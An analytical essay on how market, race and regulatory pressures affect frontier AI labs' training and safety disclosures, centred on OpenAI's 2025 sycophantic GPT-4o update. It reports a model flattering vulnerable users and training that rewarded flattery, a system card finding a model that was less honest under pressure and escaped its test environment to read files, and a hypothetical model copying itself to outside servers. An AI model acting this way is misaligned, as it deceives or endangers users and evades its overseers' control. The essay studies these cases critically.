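# How Commercial and Regulatory Pressures Shape Training Choices and Safety Disclosures at Frontier AI Labs

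## What pressures do frontier labs face, and how can we tell whether they matter?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, and those that can need a return on it. They depend on customers and usually on outside investors, compete with one another for both, and must sell on terms set by governments. The open question is whether, and how much, these pressures affect how a company trains its models, which warnings from its own tests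 it acts on, and what it tells the public.

### How a lab makes a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start by collecting and filtering data, much of it text from the web. Filtering is already a safety decision, because leaving out certain material can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. In pretraining, developers run the data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the weights to make the network better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of information but is not yet an assistant.

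The lab then fine-tunes the base model by training it on a smaller set of good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, the lab's software scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal, such as a human rating, an automatic test of whether code works, or the thumbs-up button in a chat window. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, gives an unusually plain account of what the company considers when it picks signals. It lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

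The weight a lab gives each training signal matters as much as which signals it uses. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab combines accuracy *a* and user approval *u* into a single reward, R = *w·a* + (1 − *w*)·*u*, where *w* is the weight on accuracy. A blunt, correct answer scores *a* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.4, while a flattering, less accurate one scores *a* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.9. With *w* = 0.8, the blunt answer gets a reward of 0.80 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours the blunt answer. With *w* = 0.5, the rewards are 0.65 and 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer. The preference switches at *w* = 0.625, and a slight increase in the weight on user approval can be enough to cross that threshold, even if nobody at the lab wants a flattering model.

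When a company tests a model, it chooses what to look for, how long to look, and which results can stop a launch. In spring 2025, OpenAI said its routine included automated question sets, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety tests, and a small trial in which some users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its measures of deception and false statements mainly to track progress. After the faulty update, it promised to let deception and false statements block launches too.

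A lab that finds a fault in a model must decide whether and how to fix it. Retraining is slow, but the lab can quickly change the standing instructions that accompany every conversation or the filters around the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic changed the filters, not the training, though the two kinds of change can look alike from outside the lab.

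Labs also choose how widely to release a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, went only to a small number of partners because tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic stated in that model's system card that its published safety policy had not required the restriction. Labs make many of their decisions about a model before the public hears of it. Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review that was the first of its kind at the company.

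### Who can press on a lab, and with what

Users and business customers can pressure a lab by taking their spending elsewhere. Businesses under contract can't leave as quickly as consumers, who can switch chatbots in minutes, but each one that leaves takes more revenue with it. According to PitchBook (2026), an investor-data firm, businesses accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue as of June, and more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. Consumers can also influence training directly, because a lab can use their ratings as a reward signal.

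Rivals can put pressure on a lab only indirectly, by picking up the customers, staff and investment it loses when it moves more slowly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June but said the lead might not last, citing Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites OpenAI's Charter, in which the company worried about a race in the late stages of developing human-level AI "without time for adequate safety precautions". Industry figures also use competition to argue against restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from their objection that a lab that slows its research may lose its commercial lead.

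Investors can put pressure on a lab by refusing to fund its next round. Anthropic depends heavily on continued access to money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market prospectus, counted $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. But investors will have limited power to direct the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so ordinary shareholders will be able to sell their shares but not outvote the founders on those matters. A separate trust will generally elect a majority of the directors, who must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

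Governments act as regulators and as buyers. As regulators, they can require disclosure, as California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice do, and they can suddenly close a market. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to switch both models off for every customer. The directive gave no specifics, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began returning on 1 July. As buyers, governments can award or cancel contracts, and a large agency's refusal to deal with a lab may deter other customers.

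Courts can award damages, forbid a practice, and force a company to hand over internal documents. It is unclear how much labs need to fear them because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice. The press has no formal power, but it can damage a reputation that customers, recruits and officials rely on. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) found that Anthropic listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks it disclosed to investors.

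### What labs publish

Most public knowledge of labs' safety work comes from documents that the labs write themselves. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, safety tests and known faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers tests that Anthropic mostly ran itself. It reports some unflattering results, including that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and that, during an outside partner's test, it exploited a flaw in its confined environment to read files outside it.

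A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine contain conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development.

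Risk reports cover more than system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from all the company's models together as of 15 July, and includes sections on redactions and unreleased models. Incident reports record cases in which building or using an AI system caused harm. OpenAI's post on the update that made its model flatter users is an informal example. Bengio and colleagues think there are too few incident reports, and say this is one reason nobody can tell how well labs' precautions work.

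### Telling a cause from a coincidence

It is easy to show that a lab had a motive and soon made a decision that suited it, but this does not establish that the pressure caused the decision. Anthropic's biology filters are an example. In June the company acknowledged that many users had complained of overly broad safeguards on Fable 5, and in August it loosened some of them, with the stated aim of reducing false alarms. The complaints could explain the change, but so could more precise filters, which would let a company block fewer harmless requests without reducing safety. In September Anthropic described such work on its cybersecurity filters. To call the complaints a cause, we need some reason to think that without them Anthropic would have kept the old settings, or loosened them later or by less.

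Some kinds of evidence are more informative than others about that missing alternative. Internal records and testimony are the most useful because they show reasons as they stood at the time. They include emails, minutes of launch meetings, logs of who changed a reward signal and when, and sworn statements from people who were in the room. But outsiders get them mostly through lawsuits, official inquiries and leaks, so somebody with an interest in the outcome has often chosen which documents they see, and a former employee may have seen only one meeting out of twenty.

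A company's own account of an error ranks a little lower, but it deserves weight because the company is admitting something against its interest. In its post on the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it launched anyway because users in the trial liked the result. This is direct evidence that user approval affected both training and release. It is much weaker evidence about revenue, because the post does not mention revenue and approval reflects a product's quality as well as whether it will sell. OpenAI also called its technical explanation an "early assessment", and it alone decided what to leave out.

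If labs' behaviour shifts when a law takes effect or a large customer leaves, the timing is some evidence that the pressure mattered, even if the labs don't admit it. But labs change many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and even with full access to its own records, the company could say only that each may have contributed.

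It is hard to tell from comparing labs whether a company that relies on consumer subscriptions trains its models differently from one that relies on business contracts, because there are perhaps a dozen companies to compare, and they also differ in founders, staff and technology. According to METR's count, Microsoft's framework has conditions for halting development and Amazon's has none. Both companies sell cloud computing to much the same customers, so commercial pressure does not obviously explain the difference.

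Public statements rank last as evidence, because a company writes them for an audience. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. Nolan quoted the same document's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both accounts can be right, since companies fill prospectuses with every risk over which a shareholder might later sue. Such a passage is decent evidence that a company recognises a pressure, but poor evidence of how it responded. The ranking is a rule of thumb, and a clean before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than one anonymous leak.

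### The findings that outsiders never see

Even excellent evidence about individual cases does not show how often labs disregard safety findings, meaning test results, incidents or analyses suggesting that a model could cause harm or does not behave as intended. Counting known cases will not show this either. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what problems arose during development and how models did on internal tests, and that much of this information stays inside the company. Outsiders see only what labs publish and what people leak, which is not a random sample.

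The distortion can be large. In a hypothetical example, a lab ignores 10 of 100 findings. If half of the ignored findings leak and the lab publishes a tenth of the 90 it acted on, outsiders see 5 ignored findings out of 14, or 36%. If only one ignored finding leaks and the lab publishes 60% of the others, they see 1 out of 55, or under 2%. The lab ignored 10% of its findings in both cases. Differences in whistleblower protection or staff loyalty may therefore explain why one lab has a run of scandals and another has a clean record.

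The gaps may also be worst at the most advanced labs, where the stakes are highest. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a competitor learns how far a lab has got from the lab's warning about a dangerous capability, and may speed up in response. More advanced labs lose more when this happens, so in the model they withhold warnings more often. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real labs. If it holds for real labs, published warnings under-represent the most advanced ones.

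A count of the findings that labs ignored misses the findings they never produced. In spring 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, so there was no score to ignore, publish or leak. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and it said it was not confident that it had identified all such problems. Missing findings matter because a company in a hurry saves more time by skipping a test than by running it and ignoring the result.

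## When does the profit motive favour safety?

In economic theory, the profit motive can work against safety or in favour of it. A lab may spend too little on safety because other people bear most of the harm its models could do, and because a rival may overtake it while it runs tests. But it may spend a good deal because customers pay more for a product that works and abandon one that embarrasses them. Each argument depends on assumptions that fit some kinds of harm much better than others.

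### Harm that falls on other people

An external cost is harm that a company's decision causes to others. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost society $2,000 million, of which the lab would bear $200 million. Extra testing costs $50 million and cuts the chance to 5%. The testing reduces society's expected loss by 5% of $2,000 million, or $100 million, which is twice what the testing costs. But it reduces the lab's own expected loss by only $10 million, so a lab that considers only its own finances does not run the tests.

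Now suppose that some customers value reliability, and that the tested model brings in an extra $45 million in revenue. The lab gains $55 million for its $50 million and runs the tests, although the accident is exactly as harmful as before. In general, the lab spends on safety when

Δ*p* · *L* + *R* > *C*,

where Δ*p* is the cut in the probability of an accident, *L* is the part of the damage the lab bears, *R* is the extra revenue from a safer product and *C* is the cost of the precaution. A race increases *C*, because a lab that delays a launch may lose sales. Customers can increase *R*, and liability increases *L*.

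The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its example is sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. The customer is the person who made the image, and they got what they wanted. In such cases, *L* and *R* are both close to zero, and *R* may be negative.

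### What a race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple mathematical model of how competition can lead developers to cut back on safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

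Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when μ is small.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s·e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting safety when the gain ε*se*/μ equals the loss ε/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With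 μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose *s* = 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about one another. Setting μ = 4 and *e* = 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 8% | 33% |
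| Everybody's | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. Making capabilities public can still be safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

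The model has a single prize and a single decision, whereas real labs release AI models every few months and watch their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and risk appears once the more advanced firm's capability moves ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

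Whether the firms race or show restraint depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is for both to race. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable, and a firm facing a rival that always races would do better to slow down for a while. Between the two values, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A firm in the middle range may well prefer mutual restraint and still race, because slowing down alone would only give up its lead.

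This changes the conclusion about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams decide once, so they use knowledge of a rival only to choose how much safety to give up. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to catch a rival that abandons restraint. Today's labs are closer to this second case, though openness can also backfire. In Ding's model, a published warning can make a competitor speed up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest models until they deploy them. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build up a large lead before its rival can react. Restraint in their model also depends on the disaster destroying the firms' own profits. An accident that hurts outsiders but leaves both firms in business gives neither of them a reason to slow down.

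*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the older result on the number of rivals. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More money per firm always speeds up the race, but when there are few firms it can also make the race safer, because they have enough to spend on both speed and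 safety.

It matters for policy whether labs race because they ignore harm to others or because they want the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate the two. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. Addressing either cause of racing alone would close much of this gap in risk. Removing the contest for the prize would close over 90% of it, and making each lab bear the whole danger would close roughly 60 to 70%. The second figure is inferred from the contest's 65% share of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal.

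The exact percentages deserve little weight because the calibration assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. A more robust lesson is that one lab's restraint achieves far less than a rule for all labs. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

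Labs could also agree on limits among themselves, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of US antitrust law may deter even beneficial cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead a firm to launch too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because it waits to learn from rivals' experiments at the rivals' expense. Launching too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

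*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants played a race of at least five rounds in which unsafe choices increased their own risk of a setback. Whether they played unsafely depended partly on their appetite for risk, but also on their early habits, their opponent's choices and their fear of falling behind. The participants were not running companies, and they bore the setbacks themselves, so the experiment tests the effect of rivalry and not of external costs.

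### When customers pay for safety

These race models leave out customers who would pay for a safer product. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams sell nothing before the race ends, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* excludes customer revenue from the labs' payoffs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models customers but not a race.

One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or is fined, while the provider bears no direct cost. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over the fee, decides whether to add safety training with its own data, and competes with the other agencies for travellers. Because a safer model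 saves the agencies money, they will pay more for it, so the provider also profits from safety.

But the provider receives only part of the benefit of safety training. Suppose that $50 million of training would save ten agencies $8 million each, and that the provider's bargaining power lets it keep half of any saving. It would earn only $40 million, so it would not invest, even though the total saving would be $80 million. With thirteen agencies, it would earn $52 million and go ahead. The ten agencies would willingly pay for the training jointly, but they can't arrange this because they negotiate separately.

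Competition among the agencies generally leads each of them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, since an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But fiercer competition does not always bring more safety, because it also reduces profits, and with them the return on safety. In Tsoy's model, total investment can fall as the number of agencies grows from a low level. It rises again once there are so many agencies that the provider's training, which benefits all of them, provides most of the safety.

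The model's assumptions suit frequent, modest errors. In the model, accidents increase in proportion to use, and their probability falls smoothly as developers add training data. Other assumptions are that the cost of insufficient safety training is small relative to the firms' business, that more safety data never makes an AI system less useful, and that no firm gains from launching first. Tsoy states that the analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

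The argument that profit favours safety would be hard to extend to rare disasters that harm people who are not customers. An agency loses money when a stranger is injured only if somebody fines it or customers leave in protest. If a type of disaster has never happened, there are no accident records from which to estimate how much a precaution helps, and a loss large enough to bankrupt a firm breaks the assumption that safety costs are small. The disaster may not involve a customer at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that is still in testing when it copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes.

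Customers also have to notice safety before they can pay for it. In the economic literature that Trout reviews, companies tend to take less care than they should when buyers cannot see how safe a product is. A business can count its chatbot's wrong answers, but it can't easily check whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power grid. Anthropic's claim to investors that safety attracts business customers is therefore more plausible for reliability than for protection against catastrophe. Even visible faults may be popular. OpenAI launched its flattering update in 2025 partly because users in its trial liked it.

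Some precautions serve both profit and safety. Better defences against users who try to trick a model may protect a bank's chatbot as well as the public, in which case the bank's money helps pay for public safety. When the two conflict, as with biology filters that sometimes block legitimate researchers, customers may pay a lab to be less cautious.

### Making labs pay for the harm

Liability law could supply the missing incentive by making labs compensate the people they harm. In the opening example, a lab that had to pay half of the $2,000 million loss would break even on the tests, and a lab that had to pay all of it would save $100 million by spending $50 million on them. Trout argues that liability matters more for harm to third parties than to customers, because market pressure already encourages companies to protect their customers. Liability works only if victims can trace the harm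 to the lab and prove it in court.

Lawmakers must also decide which company should pay. In an extension of Tsoy's model, moving part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider does not change total safety investment, because the provider passes the cost on in higher fees. New liability encourages care by making accidents more expensive, but it also reduces the return on safety by making the business less profitable. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

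Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the damage it might cause. If the lab in the example is liable for the full $2,000 million but has only $600 million, it can lose at most $600 million. The tests then reduce its own expected loss by 5% of that amount, or $30 million, so it again declines to spend $50 million on them.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to run the tests. If we ignore the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $200 million without the tests (10% of $2 billion) and $100 million with them, so testing would save the lab $100 million in premiums. The lab would not buy this cover voluntarily, because its expected loss without insurance is only $60 million. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

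The scheme works only if the insurer can see whether the lab ran the tests. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the lab does, and insurance may make the lab more careless because the insurer now bears the risk. Insurers can also inspect their clients, impose safety rules, pay for research and refuse cover. These powers matter in a race because an insurer has no stake in which of its clients wins. By contrast, Trout expects that premiums that only match each lab's expected losses would not reduce the advantage of moving first.

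The largest losses may be more than any insurer could cover. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and notes that ordinary policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer that covered $20 billion of a $200 billion disaster would lose a tenth of the damage, the same share that the lab bore in the opening example. The lab's own assets would add to the money available for victims. In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt most of the AI start-ups, though not Google or Microsoft. Anthropic has since raised far more money, but it has also promised to spend far more, so it is not clear how much would be left for victims.

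Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the article. The hope is that preventing disasters of insurable size will also prevent larger ones. This is plausible where both have the same cause, such as weak security, but nobody has tested it. Governments could cover losses above the insured limit and charge riskier labs more. But the US schemes for nuclear power and terrorism charge roughly flat rates, so companies save little by being careful.

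### Predictions that real cases can test

If labs improve safety because of pressure from customers, they would probably respond fastest to faults that paying customers notice and are harmed by. Broken code in a business product would get more attention than a weakness that endangers people who aren't customers, and a fault that users enjoy would last until someone else objects.

If labs behave as the race models predict, they should shorten their tests when a rival is about to launch, and a lab with a comfortable lead should shorten them less than one struggling to keep up. A shortage of money should have a similar effect, since Trout cites studies in which companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A lab's promise to hold back should weaken if its rivals do not match it.

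Labs caught in a race should also prefer rules that apply to every lab over voluntary promises of their own. Bueno de Mesquita gives this as one reason AI companies call for regulation in the UChicago News article. Established firms that want to keep newcomers out would also call for regulation, so a lab's support for it is, on its own, weak evidence that the lab wants to escape the race. Support for a rule that would cost the lab more than its rivals would be stronger evidence.

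External costs are easiest to detect when a new law or court ruling makes labs pay for harm to outsiders while customers' wishes stay the same. If labs then take more care to prevent that harm, and little else has changed, they probably took less care before because others bore the cost. If a lab gave up a large sum to protect outsiders when no law, insurer or customer required it, that would be evidence that profit alone does not explain labs' behaviour.

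## Has the pursuit of users changed how chatbots are trained?

If labs mostly fix the faults that annoy their customers, sycophancy should be slow to disappear, because many people enjoy being agreed with. The best-documented case of sycophancy is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

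### The April update

OpenAI's April update changed how the model used feedback and remembered earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised people extravagantly, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US agencies, collected examples. In one, a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

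OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer post of 2 May said OpenAI believed that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the other changes, had weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither post explains what the primary signal measures. Staff added details, which Georgetown Law also collected. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, wrote that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed to the standing instructions the model launched with.

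Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked its expert testers to check for it. Some testers sensed a problem anyway, but their impressions were the company's only evidence against good automated test results and a favourable user trial. OpenAI followed the test and trial results, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back a release if testers had concerns, even if the trial looked good. It also promised to announce small updates, with their known limitations, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

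### How an extra signal tips the balance

Adding another reward signal weakens the main one, even if the main signal's own weight stays the same. Suppose a lab scores each answer as *M* + *vA*, where *M* is the main signal, *A* is user approval and *v* is the weight on approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its own.

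The honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5*v* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.9*v*, so the flattering answer scores higher when *v* is above 0.5, which is half the weight of the main signal.

The same arithmetic shows how two changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose each change adds a signal with a weight of 0.3, and both signals favour flattery as strongly as approval does. With either change alone, the honest answer scores 0.95 and the flattering one 0.87, so a lab that tested the changes one at a time would find no problem. With both, the honest answer loses by 1.10 to 1.14. That margin is small, but training repeats the comparison over a huge number of answers, and each repetition moves the model a little further towards flattery.

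User approval still helps weed out bad answers. A botched answer that scores 0.2 on the main signal and 0.1 on approval loses to any answer that scores higher on both, however heavily approval is weighted. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings mislead when the choice is between a good answer and a merely pleasant one.

### Growth targets inside OpenAI

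In its posts, OpenAI describes the episode as a misreading of feedback and does not discuss growth. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the commercial background. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important metric.

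Engineers built many candidates for the April update, and the company chose a handful that had scored highest on intelligence and safety to test on users. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and to keep conversations going. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This suggests a more specific concern than OpenAI's account does, in which some testers had only a vague sense that something was off. If those at the launch meeting overlooked a problem that the team had already identified, that is harder to excuse than overlooking vague unease.

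The rollback was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some families have sued. The journalists were looking for such cases, so their count doesn't show how common these crises are or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after August 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, but the estimate doesn't show what caused these signs.

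OpenAI replied that its aim was "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that it tracks whether users return because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But in autumn 2024 its own researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but even then a rise in daily visits is poor evidence that users are better off.

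The thumbs ratings also extended an older practice. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story quoted by the blogger ziyunli, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Because the model was popular, engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some colleagues warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

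### Engagement, bad measurement or honest belief

Did OpenAI pursue engagement knowingly, measure the wrong thing, or sincerely take approval for helpfulness? The evidence supports some of each.

OpenAI had grounds to suspect that a more popular model was not always a better one. It is plausible, up to a point, that the company sincerely believed otherwise, since people do tend to return to tools that help them. But its published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic's researchers had also shown in 2023 that systems trained to predict human preferences often favour well-written flattery over a correction, according to a Georgetown Law summary. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, though users may have been rewarding clarity or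 kindness, which such tests would miss.

Bad measurement explains the launch decision well, because OpenAI had no sycophancy score to set against the trial results. But companies choose what to measure, and one that needs growth is likely to develop good measures of growth first. OpenAI had tracked usage since early 2023 but was still working on a sycophancy test in April 2025, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. When staff at such a company decide whether to launch, they weigh precise popularity figures against a few colleagues' misgivings, and they tend to go with the figures. Commercial pressure can shape training in this way without anyone mentioning money, and this is the most convincing account of what happened in April.

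The evidence for a deliberate strategy of flattery is weaker. The employees' testimony shows that return rates helped HH win, which ties a growth measure to the release decision, but it does not show that anyone wanted the model to flatter people so that they would return. Minutes of the launch meeting might settle this, but in July 2025 Georgetown Law listed who had authorised the release and what results the company required as open questions.

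OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update does little to show which of these explanations is right. Its most vocal users hated the update and mocked it in public, so a company interested only in growth would probably have withdrawn it too. OpenAI's later actions, when reducing sycophancy annoyed some of its customers, are better evidence.

### When users wanted the flattery back

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In the earlier example, where the flattering answer scored 1.14 and the honest one 1.10, a penalty of more than 0.04 on the flattering answer would make the honest one score higher. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic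 answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

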